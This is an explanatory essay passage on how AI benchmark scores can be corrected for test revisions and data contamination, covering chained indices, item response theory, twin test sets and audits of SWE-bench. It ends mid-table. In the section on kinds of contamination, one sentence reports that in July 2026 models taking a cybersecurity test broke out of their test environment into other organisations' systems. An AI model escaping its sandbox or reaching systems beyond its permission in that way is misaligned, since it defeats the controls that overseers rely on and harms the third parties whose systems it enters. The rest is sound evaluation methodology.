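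Weaker models lose a larger share of their score when a test gets harder, as model A did in the worked example, but that explains only part of the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on version 4.0 and 9 behind on version 4.1, which gave more weight to long tasks that a model carries out with tools. The revision changed which abilities counted, so no single number for difficulty can describe it.

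Whether a revision seems to make the test harder or easier can depend on which model is used to compare the versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5.0, which suggests the test became about 8% easier. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 53 on version 4.3, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* later showed it at 50, presumably on version 5, which would mean the test became about 6% harder. Artificial Analysis also reported that version 5.0 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

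Even when a single model is used to link two versions of a benchmark, the result can depend on the model's effort setting. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 to 20 points with version 5.0, so linking through one setting would give a different result from linking through the other.

Small patches also affect the link between versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 63 in August, after the switch to newer grading models and an update to one benchmark. Dividing the model's version 4.3 score of 51 by these scores gives a link of 0.84 for July and 0.81 for August.

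The safest linking models are probably those closest in strength and type to the models a tester wants to compare, but they are not always available. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that developers stop serving a model version after a median of sixteen months. Anyone with enough hardware can keep running an open-weight model for longer, but in 2026 those models were weaker than the leading models, and MiMo's numbers suggest that a weaker model can be a very poor link for stronger ones.

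### Chain drift

Chain drift is price statisticians' term for the error that builds up in a chained index, such as the false 1.6% fall in the bread-and-tickets example. With benchmarks, drift arises because successive links use different models.

In another example with models A and B, the test-maker moves to the harder mix and returns to the original a year later. A's scores give the first link, 32/50 = 0.64. By the second change, B has replaced A, and its scores give the second link, 65/50 = 1.30. The chained deflator is 0.64 × 1.30 = 0.83, although the test is the same as at the start. Dividing scores by it would show a 20% gain that never happened. Using log-odds makes the error smaller, but the odds still end up at 87% of their starting value.

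The Intelligence Index has never gone back to an earlier version, so we can't observe its drift this way, but we can compare two routes between the same versions. Claude Fable 5 links version 4.0 directly to version 4.3, giving a deflator of 50/64.9, or 0.77. A chain through OpenAI's leading models of the time, GPT-5.5 for the first step and GPT-5.6 Sol for the second, gives 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73. The two deflators differ by about 6% after only two links.

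Zhang and colleagues, who needed a measure of quality for models sold on an online marketplace, reduced this dependence by using every available model. They collected archived copies of the leaderboard and fitted the equation:

log(index score) = model effect + date effect + error

The date effect absorbs each change in the test, leaving the model effect. Since all the links come from one calculation, going around a loop of versions always returns to the starting point. Besides the changes of version number, they found at least five times in their archive when the scale shifted but the name stayed the same. At the revisions, the typical model kept between 56% and 88% of its score.

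The equation still has only one date effect for all models, so it averages the conflicting results for MiMo and Claude Fable 5 without explaining why they differ. Models tested only before or only after a revision also contribute nothing to the link between the two versions.

### Fitting difficulty and capability together

In school testing, item response theory (IRT) estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together, from how each pupil does on each question. When a hard new exam lowers everyone's marks, the difficulty estimates rise and the ability estimates stay the same.

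The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this to AI. In classical IRT the unit is a single question, but the ECI works with whole benchmarks because developers often publish only the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), so this is the log-odds link from the previous calculation, except that each benchmark has its own slope and the estimate uses all the scores at once.

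Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

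A model whose capability score rises from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Because the same rise in capability produces both nominal gains, the larger gain on ARC-AGI doesn't show that AI is improving faster at puzzles than at machine learning.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose model P scores 50% on benchmark 1 and model Q scores 50% on benchmark 2. We can't tell from these scores alone which model is better, because they took different benchmarks. Now suppose a third model, R, scores 73% on benchmark 1 and 27% on benchmark 2, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, R's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of benchmark 1 and 10 points below that of benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is 20 points harder. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so Q is 20 points more capable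 than P.

Without R, adding any number to both Q's capability and benchmark 2's difficulty would leave every expected score unchanged. The method needs shared models to link any two benchmarks, either directly or through other benchmarks.

The shared scores also have to fall in the middle of the range. If R had scored 99% and 1%, the formula would put the benchmarks 92 points apart. With scores of 99.5% and 0.5%, the gap would be 106 points, so a change of half a percentage point on each test would widen the gap by 14 points. The same change from 73% and 27% would widen it by half a point. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation.

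Ho and colleagues, whose paper introduced the framework behind the ECI, required each model to have results on at least four benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, or about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method estimates the rest. For example, a model with a capability of 140 that has never been tested on ARC-AGI gets an expected score of 25%. The method can therefore estimate the figure missing from the Fisher calculation, an old model's score on a new test, when nobody can run the old model.

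The formula's expected scores explained, on average, 71% of the variation in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. This is a generous test, because the formula was fitted to those same scores. The errors also differed between model families. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. A deflator built from one capability number per model would treat some of this specialisation as noise.

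Almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark at first. The curve is nearly flat in that range, so the scores barely indicate how far out of reach the tasks are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The error should shrink as stronger models are tested on them, so estimates for old benchmarks and old models can change after publication.

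### Anchors and revisions

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Shifting the whole scale, or stretching it and shrinking the slopes to match, therefore doesn't change any expected score, so two values have to be fixed to set the scale. Ho and colleagues set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The current ECI instead fixes the scores of two frozen models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

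These two numbers are a convention, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, so the 20 points between them are not a measurement. For the other models Epoch AI reports a 90% interval, which describes their position relative to the anchors. The anchors themselves have no interval, and any error in their scores spreads to everything else. (Whether dividing such numbers makes sense is a further question, as is whether the curve has the right shape.)

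Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's published capability score can change even if nobody runs the model again. Refitting makes sense if the aim is the best current estimate, but it is awkward for anyone who has written a score into a contract or a forecast. Fisher's bondholders would have had the same problem if the price index used to set their payments had kept changing afterward.

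In 2026, datamager published a chained index that never revises old scores. It sets OpenAI's o1 at 1,200 and estimates the difficulty of each new benchmark from models that already have a score. Datamager used archived leaderboards to replay four versions of the Intelligence Index. The top score on the original leaderboards fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, but the best model's score on the chained index rose from 1,571, for GPT-5, to 1,900, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

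Adding benchmarks did not change the old scores at all, but the design guarantees that, so it isn't evidence that the scores are right. A better test was to measure frozen models again on a new set of benchmarks. Their scores stayed within 1%, according to datamager, while the same revision moved the published numbers by 30% on average. Datamager had not released the code with the post, so outsiders could not yet repeat the test. Freezing also has a drawback that this test wouldn't detect. If the first few results make a new benchmark look harder than it is, the error stays in the scores of the models measured on it.

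Artificial Analysis also freezes some ratings. A model's Elo rating on AA-Briefcase depends on which other models it competes with, so it would drift as new ones joined. To prevent this, the company sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 and fixes each model's rating for the Intelligence Index when it adds the model. In October 2026 it launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

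Zhang and colleagues also fitted an IRT model to Artificial Analysis's results. They treated a benchmark as a new test whenever scores changed between two dates for more than half of the models scored on both, and the typical change was at least one percentage point. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was especially useful because it had results on 17 tests spanning 2024 to 2026. The resulting scale ranked models in almost the same order as their chained version of the Intelligence Index, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This agreement supports the ranking but is weaker support for a deflator, because two scales can rank every model the same way and still disagree about how much better each one is than the last.

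People can also serve as fixed test-takers. In 2026, researchers rebuilt the ECI with groups of people alongside the models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and poorly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ability scale can produce both rankings. The researchers therefore gave every test-taker four abilities, but only 6% of the possible scores existed and the calculation had no unique solution. To get one, they had to assume, among other things, that later models in a family tend to be better than earlier ones. That assumption may well be true, but it is a problem for a deflator, which is supposed to measure how much better the later models are.

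### What the methods assume about contamination

None of these methods has a term for contamination. A frozen model's weights stay the same, but the advantage it gets from having seen test questions can disappear when the questions change. Chain linking assumes this advantage is the same on the old and new tests.

That is unlikely, because the linking model usually predates the new tasks. It may have trained on the old questions but can hardly have trained on ones that nobody had written yet. Suppose exposure had raised model A's score on the old test from 50 to 55. Its score on the new test would still be 32, so the link would be 32/55, or 0.58, instead of 0.64. Suppose also that, without exposure, an even older model scored 40 on the old test and B scored 50 on the new one. B's gain over that older model is 1.25 ÷ 0.64, or 95%, with the correct link, but 115% with the contaminated one.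 The contaminated link counts A's lost advantage as extra difficulty, which inflates B's gain. In a chain, this error can recur at every revision that replaces public tests.

Joint estimation dilutes the effect of exposure on one benchmark by averaging it with the model's other results. Suppose exposure raises a model's score on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope from 50% to 60%. If that were the model's only result, its estimated capability would rise by 5 points, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With four clean results on similar benchmarks, the rise would be about 1 point. Averaging helps only if the other results are clean. If a developer has trained on material close to many public benchmarks, all the scores rise together, and the formula cannot distinguish this from higher capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise models for specific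 benchmarks without improving them generally.

Leaked questions can also distort the estimated difficulty. If most of the models with results on a benchmark had seen its questions, the benchmark looks easier than it is, and the capability estimate for a model that hadn't seen them is too low. Datamager chose to anchor on models instead of on repeated questions partly because questions leak. This keeps the published score of its anchor, o1, fixed at 1,200, but that score still depends on the tests o1 took in 2024, so any leaked answers that helped it then are now part of the scale.

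## Measuring how much contamination adds to a score

In the worked example, a twin test set showed that leaked questions had raised model B's score from 50 to 60. The example assumed that the twin matched the public test exactly, but real twins match only roughly. They are also expensive to build and miss some kinds of contamination.

### Five kinds of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds by what reaches the model and what would keep it out.

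| Kind | What reaches the model | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, word for word or paraphrased | A public test in text collected from the web | Keeping the questions private |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | Published case reports used to write a medical test | Questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome the question asks about | A discovery the model is supposed to predict | Questions still open when training ended |
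| Distributional | Many tasks of the same pattern | Word problems with other names and numbers | Varying the tasks and reporting the difference |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A bug fix left in a project's version history | Isolating the model and reading its transcripts |

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. A private medical test written from published case reports, for example, is exposed from the start because the reports are already on the web.

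Paraphrased questions count as direct contamination, since nobody could have paraphrased a test that stayed private. They are much harder to filter out than exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions brought a fairly small model up to GPT-4's level. Semantic duplicates are training examples that share a test question's underlying solution but look different. They count as distributional contamination in the taxonomy, since many come from people who never saw the test, and keeping it private wouldn't remove them.

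Acquired contamination is specific to each run of a test, since the same model may find the answers online in one run and have no web access in the next. A benchmark's developers therefore cannot guarantee in advance that its scores will be uncontaminated. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems.

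Published documents rarely give a reader enough to correct a score. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders code system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents, 5% fully described their controls for direct contamination, and none addressed all five kinds. (The coders often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was even possible in a given test, so the figures for that kind are rough.)

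### From leaked tasks to extra points

Suppose a share f of the tasks leaked. The model solves a share L of the leaked tasks and a share c of the clean ones, so its score is fL + (1 − f)c. If the leaked tasks are otherwise no easier than the rest, the score without the leak would have been c, and the difference is:

inflation = f × (L − c)

A leak of one task in five could explain Model B's ten extra points. If B solves all the leaked tasks and half of the others, its score is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, and the leak inflates it by 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10 points.

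The same leak affects other models differently. Model A, with a clean score of 32, would gain 13.6 points and score 45.6. A model with a clean score of 90 would gain only 2. The contamination factors are 1.43 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.02 for the strongest model, even though all three have memorised the same questions.

The formula can greatly overstate inflation if the leaked tasks are easier than the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that they usually are, because specialists write the hard questions and circulate them less widely. Suppose all the easy tasks on the old test leaked to model A, which then solves 100% of them and still 20% of the hard ones. Its score rises from 50 to 60, but the formula gives 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40 points of inflation, because it ignores that A would have solved most of the easy tasks anyway. A's success on the leaked tasks should be compared with how it would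 have done on those same tasks if it had never seen them.

Nobody can observe that directly, and outsiders seldom know f either. A twin test set avoids both problems by estimating the total inflation.

### Twin test sets

Two studies from 2024 built new benchmarks to closely match well-known ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems from 2021. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, all written by people without AI help. They started with 2,108 problems and discarded those that failed quality checks or made the answers too large compared with GSM8k's.

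They then checked whether GSM1k, the new set, was as hard as GSM8k. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, while guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two older models that had never seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the twin. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families lost points, but the leading models lost almost none. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that the leading models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test, or that their developers had filtered the data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data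 for that model alone. The mixture formula supports this, because a model that solves 95% of unseen problems can gain at most 5 points even if the entire test leaks. A leading model's small gap is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

A model that shows a gap may still do more than recite. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set stricter conditions for a twin. They chose TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and wrote new questions to match part of its section on misconceptions. They called the result a retro-holdout: a set that could have been held back from the original benchmark, but that someone wrote afterwards. It had to pass four tests:

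- Models older than TruthfulQA had to do equally well on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance.
- People had to be unable to pick out the new questions.
- The questions had to be about as similar to one another in meaning as the originals were.

The 20 models evaluated had gaps of up to 16 points. Unlike in the GSM1k study, models that companies offer only through an online service also had large gaps. Scores on the public questions were higher by 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the open-weight model Mistral 7B.

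Earlier researchers had asked the same three models to fill in a missing wrong answer from TruthfulQA. Mistral 7B produced the exact text in 15% of cases, GPT-4 in 12% and GPT-3.5 in 10%. Their gaps were in the opposite order, with GPT-3.5's the largest and Mistral 7B's the smallest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that the amount of a test a model can recite may be a poor guide to how inflated its score is.

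Passing all four tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference between the sets, which could still differ in difficulty. The difficulty comparison had margins of 3 to 8 points for the three older models, which were much weaker than the ones under investigation. Haimes and colleagues also tested GSM1k and found that it did not match GSM8k closely enough (a twin that is harder than the original is a separate problem).

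Some benchmarks can't have a proper twin. The other part of TruthfulQA, the "adversarial" one, was built by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That model is no longer available, so nobody can apply the same filter to new questions.

A twin also becomes unreliable once its questions could be in a model's training data. Haimes and colleagues guarantee theirs only for models whose training data end before January 2024, because parts of it appeared online that month. GSM1k was due to be published by June 2025 at the latest. Neither can be relied on to measure contamination in models from late 2026.

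### Training on tasks like the test

Most developers keep their training data secret, but the training data for the language model Olmo 3 is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

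For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same thing with different code. Flattening a list is a common programming task, so the function could easily have been in the data without anyone copying the benchmark.

Standard filters mainly detect shared strings of text, and none of those tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a duplicate, which is some evidence that easier tasks are more likely to leak.

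Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on one half, and tested it on both halves. The table shows the results of training on exact copies. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The last two columns compare the rise in the overall score predicted by the mixture formula, with f = 0.5, to the actual rise.

| Benchmark | Before | Copied half | Other half | Formula (points) | Actual rise (points) |
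|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.3 | 21.6 |

The formula does reasonably well on MBPP and misses nearly everything on MuSR, because it assumes that a leak leaves the other tasks unaffected. On MuSR, training on half of the questions helped just as much with the other half. A more general formula adds that spillover:

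inflation = f × (L − u) + (u − c)

Here u is the model's success on the unleaked tasks after exposure, and c is its success without any exposure. For MuSR, this gives 0.3 + 21.3 = 21.6 points.

The spillover is a serious problem for twin test sets. The other half of MuSR is about as good a twin as anyone could make, because the researchers split the questions at random. Yet a tester comparing the two halves would find a gap of only 0.6 points and wrongly conclude that the score was free of contamination.

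Semantic duplicates had nearly the same effect on MuSR as exact copies, raising the score on the other half by up to 22 points. Olmo 3 didn't improve on TrueDetective, a related test of reasoning about mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model got better at MuSR-style questions but not at similar questions elsewhere. But it scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

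The effect varied a lot between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score by more than 8 points. On MBPP, they raised the score on the other half by 7 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so at least part of the gain looks like real improvement in programming.

These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate of 4 duplicates per test question in every 10,000 training examples, and trained three models on data with that rate. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference arose because the clean model got worse late in training, so the two Qwen models are better evidence.

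Whether the MuSR gain counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. The model can answer new MuSR-style questions, so the gain is real if the score is meant to measure that ability. But if it is meant to measure reasoning in general, most of the gain may be inflation, and only a reasoning test in another format could show this.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model gets a problem description and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by removing faulty tasks from an older set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

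One reason was that many faulty tasks remained. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In most of the flawed tasks, the tests required a specific implementation or checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The flawed tasks are about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the description never gave, and GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the parameter.

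Flawed tests can lower a score by failing correct solutions, while exposure can raise it by helping a model guess what those tests check for. If GPT-5.2 solved those 31 tasks only because of exposure, they added 6.2 points to its score. Exposure may also have helped on the other 469 tasks, but nobody can tell how much because OpenAI did not build a twin. The audit is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but much weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement.

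OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained that it had also moved its public dashboard to the new test, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Within eight months, the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. An automated review flagged 27% of the tasks, and human engineers flagged 34%. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. The leading model scored higher, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Exposure could explain this, but so could tests on some of the broken tasks that are lax enough to pass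 incomplete solutions.

Testers have since changed benchmarks again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the original benchmark "Flawed". *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding-agent index with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems drawn from private code.

### When unanswered questions look like contamination

A gap between a published score and a score on fresh questions can have causes other than contamination. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a Claude Sonnet model could really answer the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model's headline score was 84.0%, but it scored 54.7% on a newer set of hard questions in the same subjects, a drop of 29.3 points.

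Most of the 29.3-point gap came from how unfinished questions were counted. The model ran out of computing budget on about a quarter of the GPQA questions, and the 84.0% score left those questions out. Counting them as wrong lowers the score to 62.6%, which accounts for 21.4 points of the gap. Models tend to run out of budget on the questions they find hardest, so leaving those questions out makes the test easier. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, scored 94.8% with unfinished questions left out and 73.0% with them counted as wrong.

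Only the remaining 7.9 points could come from contamination, and Chen and colleagues note that some of them may reflect differences between the two sets of questions. The gap is also uncertain because, with 198 questions, the margin of error on the 62.6% alone is nearly 7 points either way. Dividing 84.0 by 54.7 would give a contamination factor of 1.54, but figures under a consistent rule give at most 62.6 ÷ 54.7 = 1.14.

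### Private tests and saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) judged 29 of 60 text benchmarks highly saturated. Saturation did not differ significantly between public and private benchmarks, whereas one might expect private ones to remain useful for longer if contamination were the main reason that scores rise. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and a small number of tasks.

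The result is consistent with large real gains. If models also reach the limits of tests they have never seen, memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. But private tests are still open to derivative and distributional contamination, and only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if only a quarter of private benchmarks were saturated, compared with half of public ones, a sample of four private benchmarks would include two or more saturated ones about 26% of the time.

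The study also measured something other than inflation. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index depends on the gap between the best and the fifth-best model:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the leading models are too close together to tell apart, whether they score 95% or 40%. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of tasks.

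Suppose that on a test of 400 tasks the best model scores 70% and the fifth-best 66%, which gives a saturation index of 0.93. If contamination adds 10 points to both scores, the index is 0.91. If it adds 10 points only to the best model's score, the index falls to 0.36, and the benchmark looks far less saturated because one model was exposed to the answers. A public and a private benchmark can therefore have the same saturation index even if every score on the public one is inflated. Akhtar and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to rely on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful, but testers can't use it to work out how much of any score is real.

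### Why one deflator cannot serve every model

Price inflation is largely the same for all buyers. When the price of a loaf rises from 2 to 3, everyone at that shop pays 3. Households' inflation rates differ mainly because they buy different things, but a statistical office can still publish one index that is roughly right for most of them.

Contamination has no such common component, even among models that take the same test. These are the gaps from the studies above, in percentage points:

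| Model | Benchmark | Public score minus score on comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 13.1 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 11.1 |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 8.5 |
| Phi-2 | GSM8k | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet | GPQA Diamond | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku | GPQA Diamond | 18.7 |

The gap also varies by benchmark. GPT models had large gaps on TruthfulQA and little or none on GSM8k. The last two figures are the least certain, because the comparison set was not a true twin and another of Chen and colleagues' methods gave a much higher estimate of Haiku's ability.

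A correction improves a comparison between models only if it differs between them. The three TruthfulQA gaps average 10.9 points. Subtracting that average from each model's score would not change the differences between the models, so GPT-3.5's lead over Mistral 7B would still be 4.6 points too large.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) define inflation separately for each model. They looked for signs of it by deleting, rewriting and adding noise to parts of test questions. Several models did better on the damaged questions than on the originals, by varying amounts. The researchers attribute these gains to leftover clues that triggered memories of the test. The method is indirect, and with only 100 questions, some of the differences could be due to chance.

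Contamination is also partly under the developer's control, whereas a household doesn't control the price of bread. Developers decide how carefully to filter their data and how much to train on tasks that resemble popular tests, although filtering can fail, as it did when Olmo 3's developers filtered their data but missed the duplicates. If a tester took 10% off every score, a developer that had trained on the test would keep most of its advantage, and one that had filtered carefully would lose points its model had earned.

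Each combination of model and benchmark therefore needs its own correction, and each correction has a margin of error. If model B's public test and its twin have 200 tasks each, the ten-point gap has a margin of almost 10 points either way, and the contamination factor of 1.20 could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.4. With 1,200 tasks in each set, the range narrows to between 1.12 and 1.29. These margins cover only chance in the choice of tasks, and any mismatch in difficulty between the sets would add further error.

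Even a precise contamination factor would be of limited use. Dividing B's published 60 by 1.20 gives 50, which is B's score on the twin. A price index is useful because statisticians can measure it once and apply it to millions of wages and bills. A contamination factor applies to only one model's score on one test, and anyone who has measured it already has the clean score. Applying it to another model means assuming that both models had the same exposure and benefited equally from it. The same assumption matters when a price index for AI services uses benchmark scores to hold quality constant.

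## Separating difficulty from contamination when both change

A twin test set isolates the effect of contamination only if it is as hard as the original. But test-makers usually replace tasks because they want harder ones. When a model scores lower on the new set, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on the Intelligence Index, the cause may be harder tasks, the removal of leaked ones, or both.

### One drop and two unknowns

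Suppose a model scores 80 on an old public test and 66 on a new private one. Let k be the points that contamination added to the old score, and d the points that the harder tasks cost. Then:

80 − k − d = 66, so d + k = 14

Any values of d (the change in difficulty) and k (contamination) that add up to 14 points would explain the drop. If d is 14, contamination didn't raise the old score, and the new test is 14 points harder. If k is 14, the tests are equally hard, and the model would have scored only 66 on the first without contamination. The new tasks could even be 3 points easier, with 17 points of contamination. Running the model on more tasks would measure the 14-point drop more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each cause.

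The second equation has to come from another test-taker's scores. The standard choice is a comparison group that could not have seen either test, such as a model whose training ended before the old test came out. Its k is zero, so its whole drop in score comes from difficulty.

| | Old set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, unexposed | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Newer model, possibly exposed | 80 | 66 | 14 |

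The older model lost 8 points, so d is 8 and k is 14 − 8 = 6. Without contamination, the newer model would have scored 74 on the old set. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences and use it, for example, to compare employment in a region that raised its minimum wage with employment in a neighbouring region that did not.

The contamination estimate depends on the scale used to adjust for difficulty. On a log-odds scale, the change of tasks divided the older model's odds of success by 1.38, from 60/40 to 52/48. The newer model's odds on the new set are 66/34, or 1.94. Multiplying them by 1.38 gives about 2.69, which corresponds to a clean score of 73 and about 7 points of contamination. Adjusting by the ratio of the older model's scores instead gives a clean score of 66 × 60/52 = 76 and only 4 points of contamination.

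Sampling error is also a problem because the estimate combines four scores. If each set has 1,000 tasks and the four scores are treated as independent, the 6-point estimate has a margin of error of almost 6 points either way. The real margin is probably somewhat smaller, since both models are tested on the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

A tester who only wants to compare these two models doesn't need the split, because their scores on the new set, 66 and 52, are directly comparable. The split matters for interpreting old scores, especially those of models that nobody can run any more.

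### When the new tasks cost one model more

The calculation assumes that the change of tasks lowers both models' scores equally, in points or in log-odds. Suppose the new tasks are longer, and the newer model handles long tasks well. If the longer tasks lower its score by only 2 points, contamination accounts for 12 points, twice the estimate.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show how badly the assumption can fail. They gave language models the same questions in two formats. In the first, the model's answer was whichever option it rated the most likely continuation of the question. In the second, the model saw all four options and had to pick one. Among models trained with equal computing power, those from after November 2023 did about as well as older ones in the first format on the ARC Challenge and HellaSwag benchmarks,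 but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points respectively in the second.

A tester who switched from the second format to the first would see the newer models lose about 11 points more than the older ones, and would record those points as contamination. Switching the other way would give a contamination estimate of about minus 11 points. The questions were the same in both formats, but the newer models were better at multiple choice, probably because they had more training on it.

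One safeguard is to use several unexposed models of different strengths. If the weak and strong models lose about the same amount, the assumption is more believable. But models that predate a benchmark are nearly always weaker than current ones. To check a new test's difficulty with such models, Haimes and colleagues first had to improve the models' performance by giving them worked examples and a more helpful prompt, and by letting them choose several answers.

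Using damaged questions, as Song and colleagues did, avoids the need for a comparison group. Damage should make a question harder, so difficulty can't explain a higher score on the damaged copies. But the test can only detect contamination, not measure it, because a contaminated model may also do worse on those copies.

### The ImageNet replication

Researchers in image recognition faced this problem before those working on language models did. For most of the 2010s they compared programs on the same two sets of labelled pictures, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They often chose between designs by their scores on the test pictures, so the designs could come to suit those pictures in particular. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it inflates scores as contamination does, although no answers leak.

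In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo site used for the original dataset. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the original source collection. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

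| Program | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
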